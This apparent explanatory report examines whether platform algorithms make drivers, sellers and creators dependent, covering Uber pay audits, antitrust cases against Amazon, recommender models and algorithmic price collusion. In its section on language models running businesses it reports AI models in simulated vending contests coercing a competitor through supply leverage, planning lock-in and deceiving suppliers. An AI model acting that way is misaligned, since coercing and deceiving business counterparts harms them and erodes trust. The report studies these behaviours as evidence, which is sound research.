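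Uber's median share of the fare also rose from 25% to 29%, although the mean stayed at 25%. The stable mean supports the company's statement that its take rate had been stable for years. Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on others. It also tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, as in this invented example of three fares.

| Fare | Uber's share | Uber receives | At a flat 25% |
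|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 10% | £1.00 | £2.50 |
| £20 | 29% | £5.80 | £5.00 |
| £30 | 36% | £10.80 | £7.50 |
| Total: £60 | Mean 25%, median 29% | £17.60 | £15.00 |

The mean share is still 25%, but Uber ends up with 29% of the money. In the real data, Uber kept £8.47 for each hour a driver spent on trips between January 2020 and February 2022. Between March 2023 and October 2024 it kept £11.70, a rise of 38%. These figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation, which would account for part of the rise. Uber also has to pay its other costs out of this money.

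Many drivers complained that their pay had become unpredictable, and others have said the same to the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, which wants dynamic pricing banned. Some described their work as "waiting for the jackpot", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. To test the complaint, Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 details of each, and checked how well it predicted pay in another year. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 when predicting pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. The researchers concluded that what drivers had learned over the years might no longer help them.

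The paper's own results make it doubtful that dynamic pricing made drivers' old knowledge useless. If it had, models trained on old trips should not predict the new pay so well, yet a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024. The 2022 model may have failed because of something peculiar to that year's data. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so the new pattern could be learned, whatever had changed. If drivers did lose knowledge that was useful only on Uber, they had less to give up by leaving, which would have made them slightly less dependent.

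Binns and colleagues say that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. Passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' own habits were changing at the same time, and the audit has no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system. The 258 drivers are a small fraction of about 100,000 in Britain, and people who ask a campaigning organisation to obtain their data may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The start date is also uncertain, because Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* puts the start of variable commissions in Britain in 2022, which would mean that the audit's "before" year already included some of the change.

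### Which drivers lost

The averages combine drivers who stayed with others who joined or left. Binns and colleagues therefore also followed 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before the change and the year after. These drivers' average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. These figures do not seem to be adjusted for inflation, so they cannot be compared with the £22.20 and £19.06. Ninety-three of the 114 drivers earned less per hour than before, and 21 earned more.

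The 93 drivers stayed with Uber as their pay fell, but this does not establish that they were captive. The researchers selected only drivers who had stayed, so the sample does not show how many others left. The records also do not show what these drivers could have earned on another app. Some may have used several apps throughout and kept Uber as one of them.

Drivers who joined after dynamic pricing earned more per hour than those already on the platform. This fits the theory of lock-in, in which Uber pays well to attract newcomers and less to drivers who are unlikely to leave. But among the 114 drivers, Binns and colleagues found no clear difference in experience between those who lost and those who gained. If lock-in alone explained the changes, drivers with many years on the platform should have lost more than recent ones. Hours worked did not clearly differ between the two groups either,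 although drivers who work long hours for Uber might seem the easiest to underpay.

The drivers whose pay held steady or rose tended to accept more of the trips Uber offered them. The opposite pattern would be more likely if the software were identifying drivers who would accept any trip and paying them less. A driver who accepts most offers spends less time waiting, which raises her hourly pay even if some of the trips pay badly. She may also accept more because she gets better offers. Some drivers suspected a third explanation, that Uber sends fewer trips to drivers who turn them down. DiDi's hold control, which delays more offers in groups with low acceptance, shows that such a system is possible, but the audit provides no way to tell whether Uber has one.

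None of these differences was large. The two groups had earned similar amounts before February 2023, then their earnings diverged, and the gap narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. A system that pays each trip differently could make some drivers better off and others worse off partly because of the kinds of trips they happened to do. To show that it paid dependent drivers less, researchers would need to compare what drivers with and without good alternatives were offered for similar trips. The audit has data on the results of the offers but not on drivers' alternatives.

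### The claim in Amsterdam

*Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (TaxiPoint, September 2026) reported that Worker Info Exchange International had filed a collective action against Uber's pay system at the Amsterdam District Court on behalf of drivers in Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania. It filed there because Uber B.V., which it holds jointly responsible for drivers' personal data, is based in the Netherlands.

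The claim relies mainly on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The organisation argues that Uber's systems for setting pay and allocating work make such decisions. It also objects to the use of drivers' data to build machine-learning systems and to the transfer of that data outside the EU. It wants compensation and an order to stop the alleged harm.

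The organisation commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses. Oxera calculated that affected British drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and that their real hourly pay had fallen by £3.44. For the Netherlands, it calculated an average loss of €7,500 a year since 2022 and a fall in hourly pay of €7.15. The British hourly figure is close to the £3.14 in the Oxford audit, but this is weak confirmation because the periods differ, one side in the lawsuit paid for Oxera's work, and that side's sister organisation collected the audit's data.

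The claimants also allege that Uber's technology is meant to influence and manage drivers' behaviour as well as predict it. This accusation is broader than emergent capture because it would also cover a system that managers had deliberately built to keep drivers working. A court could find that Uber broke data protection law without deciding whether any software had learned to make drivers dependent.

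Some of the grievances are older than dynamic pay. Swissinfo's *'I'll be AI's worst nightmare'* reports that Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, sometimes worked 60 to 70 hours a week for less than €6 an hour. He says that drivers who refused too many trips got fewer offers. Uber disconnected him after he helped organise protests. The drivers' legal challenge was still under way when Swissinfo published his account on 6 October 2026. Under Dutch law, the court has to decide whether the organisation may represent the drivers before it considers whether they are right.

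## What do the cases of online sellers and content creators show?

Online sellers can use several platforms at once more easily than drivers can, but like the restaurants that need both delivery apps, they may have little bargaining power with any platform. A marketplace also decides which sellers its shoppers notice. Video-makers are in a similar position because a platform's recommendations largely determine how many people watch their videos.

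### How a marketplace chooses the featured offer

When several sellers offer the same item on Amazon, the product page puts one offer beside the main purchase button, in a position called the Buy Box. Shoppers have to look further to find the other offers. Amazon's software chooses the featured offer by a formula that the company doesn't publish in full, but an invented version shows how price and delivery speed can interact. Suppose shoppers dislike each day of waiting as much as paying another $1, and the software adds $1 to the price for each day of waiting, then features the offer with the lowest total.

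| Seller | Where the stock is | Price | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her own warehouse | $20 | 4 days | 24 |
| Ben | The marketplace's warehouse | $21 | 1 day | 22 |

Ben wins the position, although Ana's price is lower. To win it back, she could cut her price below $18, or she could move her stock to the marketplace's warehouse, which would lower her total to 21. If storage there costs her 50 cents more per item, moving is much cheaper than cutting her price. Other sellers will make the same calculation. Ownership of the warehouse is not part of the formula, and shoppers get their parcels sooner.

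Ana can become more dependent on the marketplace if she also sells through her own site and the marketplace won't ship those orders from its warehouse on reasonable terms. Say she sells an average of 100 items a week through each site, with a standard deviation of 20, and sales on the two sites vary independently. To have about a 98% chance of having enough stock, she needs the average plus two standard deviations. One warehouse serving both sites needs about 257 items, because a good week on one site often coincides with a bad week on the other. Two separate warehouses need 140 each, or 280 in total. She also has to pay for a second set of staff and deliveries. If the separate warehouse costs more than her own site earns, she will close the site, and then she has much more to lose by leaving the marketplace.

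In this version her dependence is a side effect, because the software would have featured the same offers even if no seller had another site. The dependence would be deliberate if managers deducted $2 from the total of every offer shipped from the marketplace's own warehouse, however fast the delivery. A seller using an independent warehouse that also delivered in one day could then charge less than Ben and still lose. A less clear-cut possibility is emergent capture, in which an optimiser sets the weight on speed at $2 a day, instead of the $1 a day that faster delivery is worth to shoppers, because the heavier weight discourages sellers from using other sites and so raises the marketplace's later income.

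### What the FTC alleges against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, is suing Amazon over something closer to deliberately created dependence. The FTC's complaint (2023) alleges that Amazon makes sellers use its warehousing and delivery service, Fulfillment by Amazon (FBA), to qualify their products for Prime, its subscription scheme. Qualifying regularly triples a seller's sales, according to the complaint, and Amazon acknowledges that its software favors Prime offers when it fills the Buy Box. A seller with an equally fast independent warehouse would therefore be at a disadvantage. FBA ships only orders placed on Amazon. Sellers can pay extra for a separate Amazon service that ships their other orders, but it offers no custom packaging.

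For a time, Amazon relaxed the rule and let some sellers qualify without FBA. Shoppers and sellers liked the change, but one executive told colleagues he had an "oh crap" moment when he realised that sellers now had a reason to run their own warehouses and supply other marketplaces from them. The FTC alleges that Amazon brought the requirement back to stop this. It also quotes a former head of FBA saying that sellers may not have wanted Amazon's fulfilment service but bought it to get more sales.

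If the FTC is reading these messages correctly, Amazon's managers understood that the rule limited sellers' outside options and chose to keep it. That would be strong evidence of deliberate lock-in. It would also make the case a poor example of an algorithm learning to create dependence, because the software applied a rule that people wrote.

The case also covers prices on other sites. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports the FTC's claim that until 2019 Amazon's contracts expressly banned sellers from offering discounts elsewhere. The FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has also disqualified an offer from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price off Amazon.

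It can make sense for a seller to obey such a rule even when Amazon's fees are very high. In *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, Knox (2026), an advocate whose organisation did some of the research, puts those fees at about half of sellers' revenue. If an item costs $10 to make and sells for $30 on Amazon, the seller keeps $15 after fees and earns $5, or $500 a week on 100 sales. Her own site costs $9 an item to run. If she charged $24 there, she would also earn $5 an item and might sell 20 a week, for a total of $100. At $30 she would earn $11 an item but sell only five, for a total of $55.

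| Price on her own site | Profit from own site | Profit from Amazon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $55 | $500 | $555 |
| $24, with no penalty | $100 | $500 | $600 |
| $24, and she loses the Buy Box and 80% of her Amazon sales | $100 | $100 | $200 |

Under the penalty, she charges $30 everywhere. Shoppers then have no reason to visit her site, so she never builds up the customers she would need to afford to leave Amazon. The FTC and the states suing with it say that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year.

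According to Rhodes, Amazon says the rules are about customer trust. This has some merit, since a shopper who buys a featured item and then finds it for $6 less elsewhere may feel cheated. But removing the featured offer does not help the shopper find the cheaper one. Amazon has also argued that the FTC failed to show any conduct or effects that harmed competition, as PYMNTS reported.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In 2024 Judge John Chun dismissed a few of the states' claims but allowed the case to proceed, Fortune (2024) reported. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if proved, would break the law. MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) gives the trial date as 29 March 2027. Chun will hear the case without a jury and, if he finds Amazon liable, will consider remedies separately. On 16 October 2026 Amazon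 asked him to dismiss part of the case, according to a campaign page, Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. Both sides answered each other's requests on 25 November, and their replies are due on 23 December. The trial could still be delayed, as Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays to a related Californian trial should postpone this one.

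### What the Italian authority found

Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into Amazon in April 2019, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lazio Regional Administrative Court issued ruling partially annulling Competition Authority's sanction*. In 2021 it found that Amazon had abused a dominant position and fined it €1.13 billion. The law firm Bird & Bird summarises the finding as self-preferencing, meaning that Amazon favoured its own service. Amazon encouraged retailers to use Fulfilment by Amazon (FBA) by offering their products more visibility and higher sales.

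Amazon called the penalty unjustified and disproportionate, and appealed. In September 2025 an administrative court in Rome upheld the main findings but ruled that the authority had not properly explained why it had increased the basic fine by half, according to Reuters' *Italian court cuts 1.1-billion-euro antitrust fine on Amazon* (2025). The authority then removed the increase, which left a fine of €752.4 million, according to heise's *Italy*. Amazon maintains that it should not have paid any fine and plans to appeal again. The authority plans to appeal against the reduction, according to GRC Report's *Amazon & Italy's Antitrust Watchdog Set for Fresh Appeals*.

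The Italian findings have withstood one court challenge, while the American allegations have not yet reached trial, so the Italian case is the better evidence that Amazon used visibility to steer sellers towards its warehouses. But a finding of abuse does not show how much a seller would lose by leaving. Some sellers may use FBA because it is good, and they would have to pay someone to store and ship their goods in any case.

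### Why platforms hide contact details

A seller or freelancer who knows how to reach her customers can leave a platform and take some of them with her. Or she may stay and deal directly with customers she met there. This practice, called disintermediation, is usually a way to avoid the platform's fee. Maria, the Boston driver who preferred cleaning, found clients through TaskRabbit, and each client she could call directly would make her less dependent on the site.

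*Trust and Disintermediation* (Grace Gu and Feng Zhu, 2021) reports a randomised trial at an online freelance marketplace. The trial increased clients' trust in freelancers, which made clients more likely to hire high-quality freelancers. But once trust was high enough, more clients and freelancers also bypassed the marketplace and dealt with each other directly, and the lost fees offset the revenue gained from better hiring.

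An example with invented numbers shows why. On a $1,000 job with a 10% fee, the client and freelancer can share $100 by dealing directly, but they lose the platform's protection against bad work and non-payment. If they know little about each other, that protection might be worth $150 to them, so they stay. Good information about the freelancer's record might reduce its value to $40, which gives them a reason to leave. If better information raises the number of matches from 100 to 120 but also raises the share who deal directly from 10% to 25%, the platform collects fees on 90 jobs in both cases.

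A platform can respond by lowering its fee on repeat work or by offering something regular clients still need, such as invoicing. It can also hide phone numbers and email addresses until a client has paid, which makes dealing directly harder without making the platform more useful. Hiding them also protects people from spam and from fraudsters who want to move a conversation somewhere the platform can't monitor it. Gu and Zhu's trial varied trust, not access to contact details, so it explains why a platform would hide them but doesn't measure the effect of doing so.

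Software could also discourage direct dealing without anyone having written a rule against it. Suppose a freelance site ranks people by how much repeat business they bring in. A freelancer whose clients don't return to the site after one job may have done poor work, or such good work that they now hire her directly. The platform's records don't distinguish the two cases, so the ranking would demote her in both and promote freelancers who kept their clients on the site. If the software promoted them only because it predicted more bookings from them, any effect on direct dealing would be a side effect. If it learned to use rankings to keep freelancers from building up their own clients, that would be emergent capture.

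### Creators who leave when their audience is too small

People who make videos depend more on having viewers than on any particular buyer, so researchers often assume they stay only if their audience is large enough. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that both viewers and creators can leave for good. Each viewer and creator has a position in a space of tastes or topics, and a viewer's engagement with a creator depends on the angle between their positions. Engagement is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common. In each round, the platform assigns every viewer a fixed number of creators. Viewers leave if any of these creators interests them too little, and creators leave if they get too few viewers.

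The simplest example has two creators, a cook and a gardener, and six viewers who each watch one creator per round. Two viewers care only about cooking and three only about gardening. The sixth likes both, but his engagement is 0.87 with the gardener and 0.5 with the cook, which is just enough to keep him. Each creator needs three viewers.

A myopic recommender gives everyone their favourite. Total engagement in the first round is 2 + 3 + 0.87, or 5.87. The cook has only two viewers, so she leaves. In the second round the platform can offer the two cooking fans only gardening, so they leave as well. A forward-looking recommender sends the sixth viewer to the cook from the start.

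| Round | Myopic: total engagement | Myopic: viewers of cook and gardener | Forward-looking: total engagement | Forward-looking: viewers of cook and gardener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.87 | 2 and 4 | 5.50 | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | 3.87 | Cook gone, 6 | 5.50 | 3 and 3 |
| 3 onwards | 3.87 | Cook gone, 4 | 5.50 | 3 and 3 |

The forward-looking platform gives up 0.37 in the first round and gains 1.63 in every later one. Huttenlocher and colleagues compare long-run averages, but if future rounds are discounted instead, the forward-looking policy does better whenever the discount factor is above about 0.18, compared with 0.5 for the invented streak bonus. An optimiser could therefore learn to keep the cook even if it gave later rounds little weight.

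Three of the eight people on this small platform gain, because the cook keeps her audience and her two fans can still watch her. Two are slightly worse off, since the sixth viewer gets his second choice and the gardener has three viewers instead of four. Nothing changes for the three gardening fans. So an algorithm that looks ahead to retain suppliers is not necessarily bad for them, and a short-sighted one can be much worse. Huttenlocher and colleagues construct another case in which the short-sighted algorithm loses every viewer and creator within two rounds, although different recommendations would have kept them all.

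Real departures can spread in a similar way. Huttenlocher and colleagues cite research on the live-streaming site Twitch that found that when a star left, people made and watched less in the categories closest to the star's. Smaller creators of similar material also put in less effort. But the departure model is not fitted to any platform's data, and it assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes and limits. No known fast method for choosing recommendations can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible engagement in every case, so a real system would have to use shortcuts.

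Forward-looking recommenders are probably still uncommon. Huttenlocher and colleagues describe the myopic version as similar to what many social media platforms use. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that reinforcement learning for recommendations remains largely experimental. They argue that platforms should balance exposure over time instead of at every step, partly because this can stop creators from leaving.

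### More exposure can mean more work

Creators can also stay on a platform but produce less. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, by Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), some of whom work at Meta, cites two field studies of video platforms. In one, creators whose videos got extra exposure made significantly more of them, with no loss of quality. In the other, recommending popular videos increased viewing but could reduce the number of new videos.

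Yao and colleagues model creators as competing for a fixed amount of attention by choosing how much to produce. A setting called β controls how closely recommendations follow viewers' tastes. When β is zero, every video is equally likely to appear. They find that closer matching pleases viewers in the short run but weakens creators' motivation to produce.

A small case makes the reason clear. Take two creators and two viewers, where each viewer prefers a different creator. Each video counts e^β times as much with the viewer who prefers its maker as with the other one. Write a for e^β, and let c be the cost of a video, as a share of what one viewer's whole attention is worth. Each creator produces until another video would cost more than the attention it wins, which works out to

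x = 2a / (c(1 + a)²)

videos each. With c at 0.1:

| How often viewers see their preferred creator | Videos per creator | Attention per creator | Attention minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 3.8 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1 | 0.82 |

When matching is loose, an extra video can take attention from the other creator, so both keep making more. They have little to gain from extra work when matching is close, because each has a loyal viewer. Both get the same attention in every row, but they make nearly three times as many videos under the loosest matching as under the closest, which gives the platform a fuller library and leaves the creators worse off.

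This depends on total attention being fixed. If more content attracted more viewers, creators might gain too. Still, a platform can present wider exposure as help for small creators when its main effect is to make everyone work harder. A rise in output alone doesn't show whether small creators benefit.

### When does retention become paying just enough?

In the example with the cook and the gardener, each creator ends up with exactly the three viewers needed to stay, partly because there are only six viewers to divide between them. If a fourth gardening fan joined, the gardener would have four viewers. The platform would have no reason to steer the new fan away from her, because he would not watch the cook. Creators can therefore get more than the minimum when viewers like them.

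But the platform treats any audience above the minimum as available for other purposes. One shortcut that Huttenlocher and colleagues propose starts with the creators who have the fewest potential viewers. The basic version often gives these creators more viewers than they need. The improved version can move the surplus to another creator who would otherwise leave, as long as no creator it has already secured falls below the minimum. This is a sensible way to keep as many creators as possible, but it means that a creator who becomes more popular may not get a larger audience.

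In the same example, the platform gains when creators have fewer alternatives. Suppose a rival video site closes and the creators will now stay for two viewers. The platform can then send the sixth viewer to the gardener, as that viewer prefers, and collect 5.87 in every round instead of 5.50. The cook loses a third of her audience but stays because she has nowhere else to go. The recommender in the model takes the minimum audience as given, so it can exploit this change but could not learn to cause it. A system that could affect the minimum, for instance by choosing whether creators may advertise their other channels, could gain by lowering it.

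Creators are also protected because a platform does not always gain by giving them less attention. A platform that pays a driver $2 less keeps the $2, but one that shows a creator to fewer people gains only if it has a more profitable use for those viewers' time. It has one if it can direct them to its own programmes, or to creators who receive a smaller share of advertising income. Such a platform would want to give each creator little more than the audience needed to keep her from leaving.

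Seo, Wang and Parkes (2026), in *Understanding Strategic Platform Entry and Seller Exploration*, model a similar choice in retail, where a marketplace watches which products succeed and then sells its own versions. The platform announces how long it will wait before copying a successful product. Suppose a product costs a seller $50 to develop, has an even chance of succeeding and earns $20 a week if it does. Ignoring discounting, the seller expects $10 for each week before the platform copies it, so she will develop the product only if the wait is longer than five weeks. If the platform plans to copy at once, she won't develop the product and there will be nothing to copy. A platform that looks ahead will therefore promise her about six weeks, but it has no reason to promise much more.

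Seo and colleagues find in simulations that early copying can push specialised sellers towards safer, more similar products, which gives a platform a reason to wait before copying. They conclude that a sufficiently patient platform's interests largely align with product variety and consumer welfare. That may be true of the market as a whole, but the seller with six weeks still gets close to the minimum that will keep her inventing, and she would probably get less if her other opportunities got worse.

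Comparing equally popular suppliers with different alternatives would show whether a platform favors those who could more easily leave. Suppose two creators would each get 2,500 views if viewers were shown what they liked best. One would leave if they got fewer than 3,000 views. The other has no following elsewhere and would leave only if they got fewer than 1,000. A platform that wants to keep both could give the first 3,000 views and the second 2,000. Both would stay and retention would look excellent, but the more dependent creator would lose 500 views to the other.

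## Has any platform algorithm been shown to learn this by itself?

No known study shows that a platform's algorithm learned to make suppliers dependent without being told to. The systems that Lyft, DiDi and Meituan have described each lack something they would need to learn this, and the researchers who measured drivers' pay could not see the targets and settings used to determine it. No known simulation shows a learning platform making it harder for suppliers to leave and measures the effect. The nearest evidence comes from simulated markets, from language models running small businesses, and from research on pricing and recommendation software.

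### Simulated platforms that learn

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) studies a market in which AI agents shop for consumers and a platform learns how to rank the products the agents see. When only the platform learned, it learned to give heavy weight to sellers' bids for high positions, and consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) fell by 27%. When only the sellers learned, by writing more persuasive descriptions, consumer surplus rose by 9.6%, because better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. When both learned, consumer surplus fell by 37.1%. The platform and sellers never communicated, and the harm appeared in all 100 trials.

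A simulated platform can learn a harmful policy that nobody specified, but the measured loss fell on consumers. A seller who has to bid more for her position earns less on the platform, so if anything she has less to lose by leaving.

*Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026) has more of the features needed to test for dependence. It uses reinforcement learning to find a platform's best policy in a simulated market where sellers have another sales channel and can join or quit. A platform in such a market could learn to charge more when the other channel is poor. To learn to cause dependence, it would also need an action that makes the other channel worse, such as penalizing sellers for offering discounts there. In the simulation by Seo and colleagues, the sellers do the learning, after the platform has announced its policy.

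*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) provides twenty simulated environments for testing learning algorithms in relationships that mix cooperation with competition. One environment has a platform and four app developers, with a "developer dependency" setting of 0.75. This setting stays fixed through all 100 steps of a run, whatever the platform does, so the environment cannot be used to test whether an algorithm learns to make developers more dependent.

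In the reward setting that uses it, the number is also the weight that a developer's score gives to the platform's gains, not the developer's loss from leaving. If a new commission costs a developer $5 and earns the platform $10, the developer's score rises by $2.50 (−5 + 0.75 × 10). Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in this environment. Their results can show how a platform treats developers who already depend on it, but not whether it would learn to make them dependent.

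### Language models that run a business

The nearest thing to a direct case involves a rival instead of a supplier. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, runs a contest in which several models manage vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each model is told to maximise its profits relative to the others' and that only the most profitable will keep operating. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of that model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off the supply in order to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the two older Claude models in the contest did this.

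Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a later model, Claude Fable 5, also planning to profit from a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The model finished behind both of its opponents. The behaviour varies between models. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8, released before Fable 5, fixed prices but did not use supplies as leverage. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three newer models did not collude, though all three deceived their suppliers.

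Nobody asked Mythos Preview or Fable 5 to make anyone dependent, so these episodes come close to emergent capture. However, the instructions rewarded each model for beating its competitors, so weakening a competitor counted as success, whereas a platform needs its suppliers to keep working. Nobody measured what the competitor would have lost by finding another wholesaler, either.

The models probably came to the idea differently from the optimiser in the streak-bonus example, which had to offer bonuses and see what happened. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about business, so it can propose lock-in without running any experiments. If a platform let such a model design its bonuses, a lack of past experiments would protect suppliers much less. But the model might write down its plan, as Fable 5 did, which would make the motive easier to find.

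### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Pricing research provides much better evidence that software can learn a harmful way to make money when its only target is profit. In the best-known experiment, by Calvano and colleagues (2020), two simulated firms sold competing products and each used Q-learning to set its prices. Each firm chose from 15 prices and could react to the pair of prices from the previous period, so it had to estimate 3,375 values, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 situations. The firms could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price.

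Learning took about a million periods, or 114 years if prices changed every hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cut this to about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years, with a newer method that uses each observation to update its estimates for similar prices too. In 36% of simulations, each firm would have punished undercutting enough to make it unprofitable. Where punishment did not support the high prices, a firm could usually gain only a few hundredths of a per cent by undercutting.

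There is also evidence from real markets. Frick cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. After nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years. Margins did not change significantly where only one station had adopted them. There is no comparable evidence of algorithms learning to make suppliers dependent.

Pricing software can settle on high prices without learning to collude. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that this can happen simply because firms never find out that undercutting is more profitable. Suppose two firms start with an estimated profit of zero for every price and happen to try only the high one, which earns each of them $10. When they stop experimenting, both keep the high price for good because $10 is more than their estimate for any other price, even if undercutting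 would have earned $15. The same accident can also keep prices at the competitive level. Economists call high prices that arise this way "spurious" collusion, and reserve "genuine" for high prices that firms sustain by punishing each other.

Capture could be spurious in the same way. Suppose the optimiser in the streak-bonus example started with every estimate at zero and happened to try only the bonus on independent drivers. The bonus's $6 would exceed the zero estimate for plain pay. Even with a discount factor of 0, the optimiser would keep offering the bonus to each new driver, whose account on the rival app would then lapse. The drivers would become dependent without the software having learned that dependence was profitable. An investigator who found only that a platform's offers made drivers dependent could not rule this out.

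Sellers' algorithms can learn to coordinate in a way that lowers prices for shoppers. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) simulated sellers that learned both their prices and their advertising bids. When shoppers find it tiresome to look far down a page, a top position is worth more, so competing sellers normally bid more for it and pass the cost on. The simulated sellers instead settled on lower bids, and their prices fell below the competitive level. Data from more than 2,000 search terms on Amazon fit this pattern. In the model, a higher commission would have raised the platform's profit, but a higher minimum bid would not. Sellers' algorithms may therefore reduce what sellers pay a platform, until the platform changes its fees.

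The pricing experiments show that software can learn to do harm without anyone asking it to. Dependence would be easier to learn in one respect, because a platform with 10,000 drivers can collect 50,000 driver-weeks of experience in five weeks, whereas two pricing algorithms have to learn from a single sequence of prices. It would be harder in another, because the platform has to wait for a driver's account with a rival to lapse, and having more drivers doesn't shorten that wait.

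### Recommenders that change what people like

The simulated recommenders of Kasirzadeh and Evans, and of Carroll and colleagues, are closer in structure, because a single learning algorithm changes its users and then gets more reward as a result. The simulations show that a standard learning algorithm can exploit such an effect, but they don't show that real bonuses change people in this way.

Clicks also arrive within seconds, so a recommender can learn in a single session that an article has changed what someone will click next. When a driver stops using another app, the platform does not find out for weeks or months, and the only sign may be a rise in her hours.

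The harm is also easier to assess than when an algorithm shifts a reader's tastes. That reader now enjoys the articles on offer, and it is hard to say whether the old or new tastes should count. A driver whose Lyft account has lapsed may still think Lyft was the better job, and researchers can ask her and find out what it paid.

Once the streak bonus has made every driver dependent, retraining the model keeps their pay low. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best model for the data its own use produces. A quite different model might do better if the company tried it, but routine monitoring would not detect a problem.

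### What each explanation predicts

Dependence that an algorithm has learned to create should change when the company changes the algorithm, while dependence that managers designed, or that came with the platform's size, should mostly stay the same.

| Change or evidence | An algorithm learned it | Managers designed it | It came with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company shortens the horizon or drops the retention credit | Dependence falls | Little change while the managers' rules stay | No change |
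| Company removes signals of work elsewhere | Dependence falls | Little change, unless the rules use those signals | No change |
| Internal documents | Mention only a target such as profit or retention | Discuss keeping suppliers away from rivals | Neither |
| A rival grows to a similar size | Dependence may persist | Dependence may persist | Dependence falls |

No single row of the table is enough to show that an algorithm learned this by itself. Uber's "Hell" programme reportedly identified drivers who also worked for Lyft. Removing those signals would have disrupted the scheme even though managers had designed it. Managers might also choose a long horizon because they expect it to keep drivers off other apps. The software's behaviour would then change with the horizon, as in the first column, and only documents would show that managers intended this. The FTC's case against Amazon relies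 on such documents.

Removing a signal may also have little effect if the software can replace it with another, such as regular hours. A myopic optimiser that underpays drivers who are already dependent would also stop if it could no longer identify them. To distinguish creating dependence from exploiting it, a researcher has to check whether drivers' work elsewhere fell before their pay did.

The planning horizon has to be stated in calendar time. Frick points out that a discount factor of 0.99 seems to give future profit a lot of weight, but if each step lasts half an hour, it shrinks to about 10⁻⁷⁷ over a year. Profit a week away then counts for about 3% as much as profit today, and profit a month away counts for practically nothing. With this discount factor, a bonus system would gain almost nothing from investing in a driver's dependence unless its reward includes a credit for retention.

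### Measuring how far an algorithm moves people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

P = sup over f in F of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here u is one of N people, and z(u) is some fact about her under the present algorithm. F is the set of algorithms the firm could use instead, and z_f(u) is the same fact if the firm used algorithm f. The function dist measures how far apart the two facts are, E averages over chance, and Σ adds up the results for everyone. "Sup" selects the algorithm that moves people the most (or the limit, if there is no single largest value). Using the formula doesn't require defining the market or knowing prices, which often hold up competition cases.

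For content creators, z(u) could be the length or subject of their videos. For drivers, it could be the hours they work each week on other apps. The figures below are invented.

| Driver | Hours elsewhere, present software | Hours elsewhere, new software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 4 | −12 |
| Second | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Average | 10 | 7 | −3 |

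The formula counts increases and decreases alike, so this software changes drivers' hours by an average of 5. No experiment could observe that average directly, because each driver works under only one version at a time. A randomised test would compare the two group averages and find a difference of 3 hours. That difference can never exceed the average change, so it is a lower bound on P. It is also more useful for studying dependence, because the fourth driver, who took on more work elsewhere, reduces the measured capture instead of increasing it.

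In the theoretical model of Hardt and colleagues, a monopolist has the most performative power when it can treat each person differently. Good outside options reduce this power, and two firms with interchangeable services can have none, since people would switch rather than accept any burden to satisfy either firm. They also prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering people rather than just learning from them as they are. If no possible version of a platform's software could change drivers' work elsewhere, the platform could not profit from changing that work. A test covers only a few versions, though, so it can prove that a platform has this power but not that it has none.

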